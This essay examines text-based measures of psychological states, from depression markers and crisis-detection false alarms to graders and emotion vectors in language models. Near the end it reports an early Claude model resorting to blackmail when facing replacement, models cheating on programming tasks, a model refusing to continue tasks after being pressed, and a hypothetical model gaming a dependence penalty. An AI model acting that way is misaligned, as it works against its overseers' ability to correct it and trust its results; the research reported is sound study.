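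Many studies of English text have linked depression to frequent use of "I", "me" and "my", which researchers often interpret as a sign of self-focus. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) tested this link on the Facebook posts of 868 Americans, half Black and half White, matched for age and gender. All had completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire.

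White participants who were more depressed used "I" words more often. Among Black participants, the rate didn't change with depression, although it was higher overall and varied about as much from person to person. A program that flagged everyone above a fixed rate of "I" words would tend to flag more Black users without identifying which of them were depressed. Five of 23 groups of negative emotion words showed the same pattern, including words about worthlessness and about not belonging.

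Rai and colleagues then trained models on one group's posts and tested them on each group. The figures are correlations with the questionnaire.

| Trained on posts by | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

With 434 people in each group, chance would typically shift a correlation by about 0.05, which is too little to explain the gap between 0.39 and 0.13. Models that used BERT embeddings showed the same pattern.

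A shortage of Black writers in the training data, a common explanation for such gaps, can't fully explain this one, because the model trained only on Black participants' posts predicted their depression no better than the other model did. A much larger sample might reveal other patterns. Depressed Black participants may show their depression in their tone of voice, which text doesn't record, or may prefer not to show it on Facebook. The questionnaire may also measure depression less well in one group, which would lower the correlation for any model.

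Studies in other languages cast further doubt on "I" as a general marker of depression. In *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis*, first-person singular pronouns contributed little to a model for Weibo users. Depressed users often left out the subject of a sentence, and Chinese speakers sometimes use "I" to show closeness to the listener. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link in Korean speech between these pronouns and the severity of depression. Korean speakers also omit pronouns, but everyone in the study had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which may have weakened the link. Words about death and negative emotion increased with depression in the Korean study, so some markers may transfer better than others.

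### Equal flag rates and equal accuracy

*From Lexicons to Large Language Models* compares groups in the healthcare survey data by a ratio called disparate impact:

disparate impact = share flagged in the protected group / share flagged in the comparison group

"Flagged" here means that the method predicts a high score, such as high anxiety. A ratio of 1 means parity between groups. The table shows the ratios for nonwhite relative to white participants, followed by each method's average distance from 1 by race and by sex.

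| | LIWC with trained weights | LSTM (a small neural network) | Fine-tuned BERT | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about seeing a doctor | 0.845 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.960 |
| Trust in doctors | 1.064 | 1.085 | 1.078 | 1.021 |
| Health numeracy | 0.665 | 0.647 | 0.662 | 0.713 |
| Health literacy | 1.036 | 1.148 | 0.928 | 0.988 |
| Average distance from 1, race | 0.148 | 0.172 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
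| Average distance from 1, sex | 0.122 | 0.079 | 0.086 | 0.048 |

GPT-4o was closest to parity by both sex and race, as the article concludes. LIWC was furthest from parity by sex, but by race the LSTM was further than LIWC, which was practically tied with BERT. The article's conclusion that LIWC is the most biased method on both measures is therefore correct only for sex. "LIWC" here again means the trained classifier, not an ordinary dictionary score.

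Numeracy accounts for much of the distance by race, because every method predicted high numeracy about 30% to 35% less often for nonwhite participants than for white participants. Without numeracy, the average distances fall to 0.085 for LIWC, 0.111 for the LSTM, 0.082 for BERT and 0.024 for GPT-4o. Whether the numeracy ratios are a fault depends on how each group scored on the actual number problems. If a smaller share of nonwhite participants scored high, even a perfect classifier would have a ratio below 1.

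A ratio of exactly 1 doesn't establish equal accuracy either. Suppose a program screens 1,000 people in each of two groups for distress.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In distress | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged and in distress | 80 | 20 |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| False alarms among people not in distress | 2.2% | 8.9% |

The ratio is 1, yet the program misses 20 distressed people in group A and 80 in group B. A program that flagged people at random would also have a ratio close to 1.

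A program can also flag two groups at different rates when it detects distress equally well in both. Suppose it flags 80% of distressed people and 5% of the others in each group, as invariance requires, but 10% of group A and 20% of group B are in distress. It flags 0.80 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5% of group A and 0.80 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 20% of group B, a B-to-A ratio of 1.6, although equally distressed people have the same chance of being flagged. Forcing the ratio to 1 would mean missing more distressed people in group B or raising more false alarms in group A.

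Recall and false alarm rates for each group are better evidence of invariance than flag rates, but they require a trustworthy criterion in every group and, when the state is rare, large samples. At a base rate of one in a thousand, researchers would have to assess about 100,000 people in a group to find 100 real cases. Few smaller languages or dialects have test sets near that size.

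## Safety decisions about users

A chatbot company can use scores of users' psychological states in three main ways, which differ in how much harm a mistake can do. It can estimate how common a state is, where one wrong score harms nobody but a consistent bias makes the estimate inaccurate. It can change how the chatbot responds, for example by showing a helpline number. A false alarm is then usually a minor nuisance. It can also alert someone else, such as a parent, a friend or the police, in which case a false alarm can expose a private conversation or send armed police to the user's home. In both the second and third uses, missing a person at risk can result in a death.

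### How common distress is among users

In October 2025, OpenAI published three estimates of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress or dependence. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated the head counts in the last column by multiplying these shares by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
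|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. In the first row, only the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, so the share of users would probably be higher if it included them too.

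ChatGPT has grown since then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new percentages. By September 2026 the company claimed over 1 billion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If the 0.15% rate still held, that would be 1.5 million people a week. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used the October 2025 data that month to estimate more than a million.

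OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot. A short calculation shows why. A detection system flags some people who are in the state and some who aren't, so the true share has to be worked out from the flagged share:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

Suppose a system flags 0.15% of users and has a recall of 90%. With no false alarms, the true share is 0.17%. If the system wrongly flags one user in 2,000, the true share is 0.11%, and if it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it is 0.06%. OpenAI published its estimates without its system's recall or false alarm rate, so outsiders can't make this correction.

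A company could avoid most of the problem by having trained reviewers read a random sample of conversations. At this base rate, a sample of 100,000 users would contain about 150 cases, enough to estimate the share to within roughly 16% of its true value. But the reviewers would have to read the private chats of nearly 100,000 people who showed no such signs.

### False alarms among a million users

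Decisions about individuals are harder. Suppose a program screens a million users, 1,500 of whom (0.15%) are in the state it is meant to detect, and it flags 90% of those 1,500. Its specificity is the share of the remaining users whom it correctly does not flag.

| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Missed cases | 150 | 150 |
| False flags | 9,985 | 999 |
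| Precision | 12% | 57% |

At 99% specificity, the program is wrong about only one unaffected person in a hundred, and still seven of every eight flags are false.

The results of Song and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT on Reddit posts imply a specificity of about 98.1%. If 0.15% of chats were suicidal and the error rates stayed the same, about 7% of the chats it flagged would be suicidal. This precision could be higher if ordinary chats are easier to tell from suicidal ones than the harmless Reddit posts were, or lower if the classifier works less well outside Reddit.

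This problem doesn't show up in the AUC, which is the area under a graph of recall against the false alarm rate. False alarm rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the graph's width, so a classifier's performance there can change its AUC by 0.01 at most. Yet that range is almost all that matters to a company with a million ordinary users. If scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, a program with 90% recall and 99% specificity has an AUC of 0.995, and one with 90% recall and 99.9% specificity has an AUC of 0.999. Most readers would call those two results equal, although the second program's precision is nearly five times the first's.

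Specificity per person can be much lower than specificity per text, because each person writes many texts. School monitoring software, which scans pupils' documents and messages, may check a hundred texts by one pupil in a term. With a specificity of 99.9% per text and independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. In a school of 1,000 pupils, the software would wrongly flag about 95, compared with one or two real cases at a base rate of 0.15%. In practice, the same number of false flags would be spread over fewer pupils, because a pupil writing an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* may set off the software several times.

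### Word lists and language models on crisis conversations

The comparison most relevant to these decisions comes from Crisis Text Line, a US charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message. Low and colleagues used its conversations to test whether different methods could recognise 13 issues, including suicide, self-harm and bullying. They checked the methods' answers against the label that the counsellor chose straight after each conversation. For each issue, they used up to 4,000 conversations for training and 600 for testing, half of them about that issue. They repeated the test with posts from 11 Reddit forums, using the forum's topic as the label.

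The Suicide Risk Lexicon, one of the methods, has words and phrases for 49 risk factors, such as hopelessness and feeling like a burden. GPT-4 Turbo drafted the lists and clinicians checked them. Both this lexicon and LIWC-22 had weights learned from the training texts. The embedding method took the highest similarity between any clause of the text and any of the lexicon's most typical phrases. The table shows each method's average AUC over all issues and what share it recognised of the phrases that clinicians considered most typical of an issue.

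| Method | Training texts | AUC, crisis line | AUC, Reddit | Typical phrases recognised (crisis line / Reddit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC-22 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 74% / 82% |
| LIWC-22 | 4,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 77% / 88% |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 300 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 97% / 96% |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 4,000 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 99% / 98% |
| Embedding similarity | none | 0.82 | 0.83 | 100% / 84% |
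| Gemma 7B, prompted | none | 0.82 | not tested | 91% / not tested |
| GPT-4o, prompted | none | not tested | 0.91 | not tested / 94% |

The specialised lexicon did better than LIWC at every training size and scored slightly above GPT-4o on Reddit. So a word list that clinicians built for the purpose, with trained weights, can compete with a prompted model from 2024. However, GPT-4o had no training texts, and when a language model's answer was unreadable (about 3% of cases), the researchers gave the text a random score. These random scores could have lowered the AUC by up to 0.03, which is more than the gap between GPT-4o and the lexicon. The lexicon also had an advantage on the typical phrases, because they came from its own lists.

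Low and colleagues did not send crisis-line conversations to commercial models, for privacy reasons. A charity or school that faces the same restriction could still use a lexicon, which runs on any laptop. However, a lexicon matches only the exact phrases on its list, so one that includes "suicide attempt" would miss "attempted suicide".

An AUC of 0.93 would be far too low for a chatbot company. If the scores of affected and unaffected people form bell curves of equal width, a program with that AUC finds only about 41% of cases at 99% specificity. At a base rate of 0.15%, only about 6% of the people it flags would be affected. The test was harder than the company's task in one respect, because the other texts were also about personal problems rather than recipes or homework. A keyword list without trained weights would also have trouble reaching 99% specificity, because no more than one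 unaffected user in a hundred could write any listed word in a week. That rules out ambiguous words such as "die" and "kill". Longer phrases such as "end my life" would cause fewer false alarms but miss people who only hint.

Low and colleagues' second study was closer to a decision about an individual. They tried to predict which conversations would end with a supervisor calling the emergency services. The test set had 206 such conversations and 2,152 with people who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, means or timeframe. A program trained on similarity scores for the lexicon's risk factors predicted about as well from the first three-quarters of a typical conversation as from all of it, so it might alert a supervisor earlier.

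Talk of lethal means was by far the strongest predictor, largely because the researchers chose a comparison group made up entirely of people without access to means. They also left out people with a plan but no immediate intent, who are probably the hardest to classify. The base rate in the test set was about 9%, roughly 60 times the rate among ChatGPT users. A program with 90% recall and 99% specificity would have a precision of 90% on the test set, but 12% among the million chatbot users. A supervisor on a crisis line could therefore trust the program's alerts, but most of its alerts on a general chatbot would be false.

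### Helpline banners and more careful replies

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe using learned models, rather than word lists, to detect suicidal users. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a small classifier that scans active conversations on Claude.ai. When it detects possible suicidal thinking, or fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, a banner offers helplines and other support in the user's country. Because the classifier is meant to detect such fiction, showing the banner to a novelist is not a false alarm. Detecting conversations in which a helpline might be useful is easier than telling who is suicidal, and it is enough for a banner that takes only a second of a novelist's attention. Anthropic reports how often Claude's replies were appropriate, but not how often the classifier misses a case or raises a false alarm.

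ChatGPT also uses earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces safety summaries, which are short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of risk and that ChatGPT uses only when a serious concern arises. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken note about a user's past could lead ChatGPT to misread an innocent question weeks later.

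OpenAI reports that the summaries and related training improved the rate of safe replies by 39% in suicide and self-harm scenarios that ran over several conversations. It did not publish the starting rate or how often the system treats an ordinary user as being at risk. In ordinary chats, it found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This suggests that the average user loses little, but it is almost no evidence about the few people the system wrongly treats as suicidal, because if they are 1% of users, their annoyance would barely change the average.

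OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. It also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations.

### Alerts to parents and friends

Alerting another person requires stronger evidence, and companies usually add a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the procedure for adults who have named someone to notify. If the automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, ideally within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but none of the chat.

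A small team could not review every flag in the calculation above. With a billion weekly users and 99.9% specificity, the program would produce about 2.35 million flags a week. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing them would take about 9,800 full-time reviewers. A small team could therefore review only flags for users who have named a contact, or cases that score far above the cutoff for showing a helpline number. A higher cutoff produces fewer false alarms but misses more cases.

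The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested the similar alerts that OpenAI offers parents. Testers wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's account. None of these new accounts triggered an alert; only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that child psychiatrists had judged 251 of the 450 prompts serious enough to warrant a crisis resource.

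Two alerts for 251 serious prompts is not a recall of 0.8%. The psychiatrists decided whether a teenager should see a helpline, while OpenAI promises to alert parents only in limited high-risk situations, and one alert may be meant to cover many messages. The finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made is easier to interpret, because there the test and the response match. (The institute takes some of its funding from the AI industry, including companies whose products it tests.)

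OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take several hours because of identity checks, and that alerts then go out within an hour. Common Sense Media said some of the accounts had been linked for more than three hours. The older accounts had both a long history of sensitive topics and plenty of time to finish linking, so either could still explain why only they produced alerts. Testers could distinguish these explanations by using accounts that have been linked for weeks and used only for homework.

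There is a statistical reason to make alerts depend on a user's history. A flag from a program with 90% recall and 99% specificity multiplies the odds that a user is at risk by 90, which raises the probability from 0.15% to 12%. A second, independent flag would raise it to 92%. But requiring two flags lowers recall from 90% to 81%, and a user's flags are rarely independent, since a novelist writing about suicide may set off the program every evening. The rule would also miss a teenager who first writes about suicide on the night of an attempt.

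### Reports to the police

Two cases from 2026 show both kinds of error that a company fears, though they involve violence against others rather than suicide. In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in the western Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that eight people died and about 25 were injured. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said its reviewers had banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for contacting police.

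Detection worked in the Tumbler Ridge case, and a more accurate classifier would not have changed the outcome. OpenAI has since lowered its threshold and told Canadian authorities that it would now refer the same account to the police, as The Logic reported. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* adds that the company will report threats even if the user names no target or time. The new rule will lead to reports about more people like the attacker, and also about more people who would never have hurt anyone. Newspapers cover attackers who went unreported, but mistaken reports mostly stay private.

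*'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a woman in Florida who allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office and, a day later, that she had a new gun. Anthropic's system flagged the messages, human reviewers reported them, and deputies arrested her at home. She later said she used AI like a "diary". She faces a felony charge, and nobody can know whether the report prevented a shooting or led to the arrest of someone who was only writing down an angry thought.

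In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

Whether 12% precision is acceptable depends on what follows a flag. Low and colleagues recommend a net benefit analysis, which weighs correct flags against false ones:

net benefit = correct flags − w × false flags

Here w is the harm of one false flag divided by the benefit of one correct flag. The table applies invented values of w to the million users above.

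| Response | w | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 0.01 | 1,250 | 1,340 |
| Message to a chosen friend | 0.1 | 352 | 1,250 |
| Police visit | 1 | −8,635 | 352 |

The same program is worth using if each flag shows the user a banner, but it does serious harm if each flag sends the police. Raising its specificity matters little for the banner but determines whether the program is worth using for police visits. Anyone can dispute the values of w, which is a good reason for a company to publish the values it uses.

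Some harms are hard to include in the formula. At 12% precision, reviewers read the private conversations of about seven people who are not at risk for every one who is. If the program also mistakes a dialect for distress or anger, as several emotion tools do with African American English, reviewers will intrude on speakers of that dialect more often than on other people.

People may also stop writing about their worst thoughts once they know that somebody might read them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died by suicide. An alert might have reached someone who could help her. But she might well have hidden these thoughts from ChatGPT too if she had expected it to alert her parents.

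If a fifth of the 1,500 users at risk stop disclosing their risk, a program that detects 90% of the rest will find 1,080 people instead of 1,350, with the same number of false flags. Those who stop disclosing also lose any support the chatbot gave them. An opt-in system such as Trusted Contact should deter fewer people than a compulsory one, because users decide in advance who will be told.

### Whether a flag helps the person

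OpenAI argues for Trusted Contact on the grounds that social connection protects people against suicide. That is a reason to expect alerts to help, but a worried text that a friend sends because of an alert may not protect someone as friendship does. Neither the announcement nor the company's other posts on these systems report what happened to users after they were flagged. They report measurements of the chatbot's replies, which can improve without making users safer.

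The available evidence on alerts is mostly opinion, some of it from people with direct experience. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that members of her peer support groups, who have lived with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts, wanted a way to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would sign up, because those seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. If she is right, the feature will reach the people who already have support.

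Few people may know about Trusted Contact. An NPR producer who opened a new account saw no mention of it, and when she asked about it, ChatGPT's voice mode at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

A company could test the feature by inviting a random half of its users to name a contact and later comparing the two halves. Deaths are too rare to be a good outcome to compare. At a suicide rate of 0.01% a year, if each half had a million users, each would have about 100 suicides a year, and a fall to 80 in the invited half could easily be chance. If only a tenth of those invited signed up, the expected fall would be far smaller. The company could instead survey both halves, asking people who had gone through a bad period whether they had talked to anyone about it and whether they had held anything back from the chatbot because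 of who might find out.

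## Safety decisions about model outputs

Companies also score the chatbot's replies, mostly to decide whether a new model is fit for release or needs more training. They look at the emotional tone of the replies, how much empathy they convey, whether the chatbot flatters users or encourages them to depend on it, and its statements about its own feelings.

Readers' labels are a sensible criterion for tone and perceived empathy, but judging whether a reply flatters users or encourages dependence also requires facts from outside the reply. Whether "This is a brilliant plan" is flattery depends on how good the plan is, and "I'm always here for you" may comfort one user but help to isolate another.

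### Why evidence from human writers doesn't carry over

Studies that link certain words to depression compare people's writing with their questionnaire answers. Those answers can be wrong, but they draw on something besides the text the researchers are scoring. A model's questionnaire answers are just more text from the same system. If training has made a model sound cheerful, both its chats and its questionnaire answers will be cheerful, so their agreement is only weak evidence of its psychological state.

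A model's style also depends partly on instructions that someone else controls, so a sudden change in tone that would be worrying in a person may only reflect a new instruction. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, had two small open models reply to Reddit-style posts labelled by emotion. With no standing instructions, Qwen3-4B answered only 18% of angry posts in an angry tone. When the instructions read "You are very emotional", the share of sad posts that received a sad reply rose from 56% to 95%, but the share of sad replies that went to posts that weren't sad also rose, from 50% to 85%. These figures are rough because another Qwen model supplied the labels.

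Developers can also set the tone of a model's output by adjusting the internal components that drive emotional expression. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* and got the requested emotion in 99.65% of test cases.

### Word counts on model-written text

Researchers have nevertheless run LIWC on a lot of model output. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) compares the work of well-known writers with imitations by three models from 2024. The table gives the median LIWC Tone score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher for more positive text.

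| Writer imitated | Original | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walt Whitman | 51 | 66 | 45 | 72 |
| William Wordsworth | 63 | 85 | 61 | 85 |
| Donald Trump (tweets) | 20 | 76 | 3 | 34 |

These scores support the claim that GPT-4o and Claude made all three writers sound more cheerful than they were. They measure the style of the text and are not evidence that Gemini was in a worse mood than GPT-4o when it wrote the tweets.

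*Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for texts that express anger, fear or sadness. Human texts scored close to zero on Tone, while texts by DeepSeek and GPT-4o scored markedly differently. The models' scores must have been higher, meaning more positive, because the scale starts at zero.

The pattern doesn't hold for all kinds of text. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) finds that model text is consistently more neutral than human text, but that studies disagree about whether it is more positive or more negative. In one study, news articles by models contained less fear and anger than human ones. In another, hotel reviews by models were more emotional than human ones, which is unsurprising, since asking for a hotel review more or less means asking for enthusiasm. A figure for the emotionality of AI text is therefore hard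 to interpret without knowing the genre and the prompt.

Word counts are more useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts. The dictionary stays the same between versions, which may not be true of a learned grader. A sudden doubling of positive emotion words is a good reason for someone to read the replies.

Word-count dictionaries are poor measures of empathy. Suppose a user writes that their mother has died. The reply "I'm so sorry. Losing her must hurt" has seven words, and three of them ("sorry", "losing" and "hurt") would be on many lists of negative emotion words, so it scores 43% negative. The reply "Great question! Happy to help" scores 40% positive. A company that chose the model with the most positive replies would favor the second reply, even though the first is better.

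### OpenAI's graders and its clinicians

A learned grader can take the user's message into account. It is usually a language model prompted to check whether the reply complies with a written policy. For example, OpenAI published scores from both graders and clinicians for its October 2025 update of GPT-5. The company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing ideal and undesired replies in different kinds of sensitive conversation. Its graders then scored two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated about 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 and from older models, including GPT-4o.

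| Conversations about | Graders: August GPT-5 complies | Graders: October GPT-5 complies | Fall in non-compliance | Clinicians: fall in undesired replies, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 94% | 42% |

The fourth column is calculated from the second and third. Clinicians and graders agree that the new model is better but differ on how much, especially in the first and last rows.

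The choice of test conversations explains part of this. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. A model scores low on a test built from its own known failures, and the October model would also score low on a new test built from its failures. So, as OpenAI points out, the 27% and 92% scores do not show how often the models reply well in ordinary use.

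Graders and clinicians may also apply different standards. The addendum describes the graders' main measure as "not_unsafe", meaning that the reply contains nothing the policy forbids. A cold reply that lists a helpline number might pass, though a clinician might call it undesirable.

The clinicians' rate of agreement with one another, 71% to 77%, can't be compared directly with the 92%, which is the share of replies that passed, but it does limit how well anyone can check the graders. Suppose each reply has a correct verdict, each clinician reaches it with probability a, and their errors are independent. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

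agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If agreement is 71%, a is about 82%, and if it is 77%, a is about 87%. Even a perfect grader would therefore match a single clinician only 82% to 87% of the time. A grader that matched one 95% of the time would have to share some of that clinician's mistakes. Neither of OpenAI's documents reports how often its graders matched the clinicians.

Clinicians' errors also make an improvement look smaller than it is. If each clinician is wrong about 15% of replies, a true fall in bad replies from 73% to 8% would appear as a fall from 66% to 21%. The measured reduction would be 69% instead of 89%, still far above the 39% that the clinicians found. Their errors therefore probably explain some of the gap, and the choice of conversations and the different standard would have to explain the rest. The comparison with GPT-4o rather than the August GPT-5 is unlikely to explain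 it, because OpenAI had earlier reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies.

If three clinicians are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict would be right 94% of the time. But some disagreements may be about values, in which case there is no correct verdict. One of OpenAI's example replies, to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are putting thoughts into their head, includes the sentence "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." Some clinicians might want the belief contradicted that plainly, while others might prefer to ask about the fear and leave the belief alone for now. A grader has to favor one approach, and that choice will then apply to millions of conversations.

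### Emotional wording and activity inside the model

Researchers can look for signs of emotion in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations on that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns that also appear in neutral text. Researchers can then score new activations by projecting them onto the vector, much as Deng and Li projected posts onto an axis between anchor words.

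The vectors respond to more than vocabulary. When only the number of milligrams changes in a user's message about taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" score rises as the dose becomes dangerous.

The researchers also used steering, which means adding vectors to the model's activations, to see whether its behaviour changed. In one test, an early version of the model acted as an email assistant that learns it will be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of cases. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this rate to 72%, and that steering it the other way lowered the rate to 0%.

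Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the research, reports results from programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. Lowering the model's internal representation of "calm" increased cheating and produced outbursts in capitals. Raising "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the text stayed composed and methodical. A dictionary or learned classifier that measures emotional wording would have missed those cases.

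Cheating is also a criterion that anyone can check, which text-based measures of a model's feelings usually lack. And steering is the kind of experiment that some theorists of validity prefer to correlations. (Anyone who thinks that models might have feelings could object to it for the same reason that ethics boards object to making people desperate.)

In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the model's wording with its internal activity. The model answered 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as how it felt about the conversation ending. A language model judged the emotion in each answer, and emotion vectors were used to measure Mythos Preview's internal activity. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for how pleasant the emotion was, so the two measures shared between 3% and 21% of their variation.

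A mismatch between the emotion a text expresses and its vector scores can reflect the text's topic rather than a hidden feeling. In one answer, the model described "something that functions like resistance" and added that this was not exactly distress. The judge scored the expressed emotion at 1.2 out of 10, while the depression score was two standard deviations above its average. The vectors respond to the concept of distress even when the text denies it. This may be the same problem that word-count dictionaries have with "I am not sad anymore", where they count "sad" despite the negation.

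An emotion signal in a model's activations may also reflect the user's emotion rather than the model's. Zhang and Zhong could detect the anger or fear in a user's message from the activations hundreds of tokens into the reply, even though the models seldom replied angrily. A safety team that detected anger in the activations during a calm reply would need to determine whether the signal came from the user's message.

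### Expressed distress in welfare assessments

Anthropic now publishes assessments of its models' possible welfare, which include counts of expressed distress. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers about 20,000 conversations on Claude.ai. An automated tool found negative emotion in 1.5% of them, and about 90% of those involved a failed task, such as repeated errors that the user had to correct. The rate of negative emotion in coding sessions was 0.7%.

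Such monitors can miss behaviour when the text has no emotional wording. Several employees reported that Mythos Preview had given up on a task as too difficult and refused to continue, even after they pressed it. The monitors had not flagged any of these sessions.

Sometimes a model's words match its activations. In one session, a broken tool returned no output 847 times in a row. The activation score for "desperate" rose gradually, and the model wrote "This is getting desperate" in a code comment.

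Goldenberg and Gross think such findings concern representations of emotional concepts, not emotions. They argue that an emotion reorganises how a person processes everything else, as when fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes what the person wants to do. In their view, Claude's vectors only influence the output, as any other part of the context does. They also find it suspicious that each emotion has one consistent vector, because brain activity during a human emotion varies a lot between people and occasions. This second argument is weaker because the vectors are averages over 1,200 stories, so the method would produce one vector per emotion however much the individual cases varied.

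Expressions of regret can be explained even more simply as politeness that models learn from human writing. *Anthropic Is Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to tests that treat remarks such as "That inconsistency is on me" as possible signs of a negative self-image.

There are reasons to take expressed distress seriously even without proof that a model has feelings. Anthropic argues that it would be a mistake to be confident that its models have no morally relevant experiences. It also reports that the "desperate" score sometimes rises before a model cheats. A safety team can act on that warning whatever it thinks about machine consciousness, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything.

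The model's self-reports don't settle the matter. Mythos 5.1 rated its circumstances at 4.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral, but 93.9% of its responses included the caveat that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic doubts that this caveat reflects real self-awareness, since the training data may contain discussions of this problem, so the caveat might also come from training. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, which criticizes the assessment of an earlier model, concludes that the model had "learned to give approved answers on self-reports".

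Scores based on a model's internal activations can also change with how a question is introduced. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* reports that Mythos 5's joy and tranquillity scores were higher, and its sadness and fear scores lower, when the question came with an introduction from Anthropic's welfare team. Something in the model may respond well to concern, or the introduction may make a contented answer more likely, with the activations reflecting the answer to come. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet separate welfare from character, tone and the model's awareness that it is being tested.

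### When the score becomes the target

All of these measures become less trustworthy once developers train a model to score well on them. Suppose a company tries to discourage dependence by penalising replies that contain "always here for you" or "need me". The model could learn to write "come back any time, nobody else gets you like I do" instead. Its replies would then score perfectly while encouraging more dependence. At least anyone who reads the list of penalised phrases and a few replies can see the fault.

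A learned grader would probably catch that sentence, but it can have other biases. If it tends to pass any reply with a gentle opening and a helpline number, training will teach the model to write such replies, even to a novelist who wants help with a plot. Using a grader for one fault can also push a model towards the opposite fault. Because it measured both faults, Anthropic was able to report that Claude Sonnet 5 flattered users much less than its predecessor but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising.

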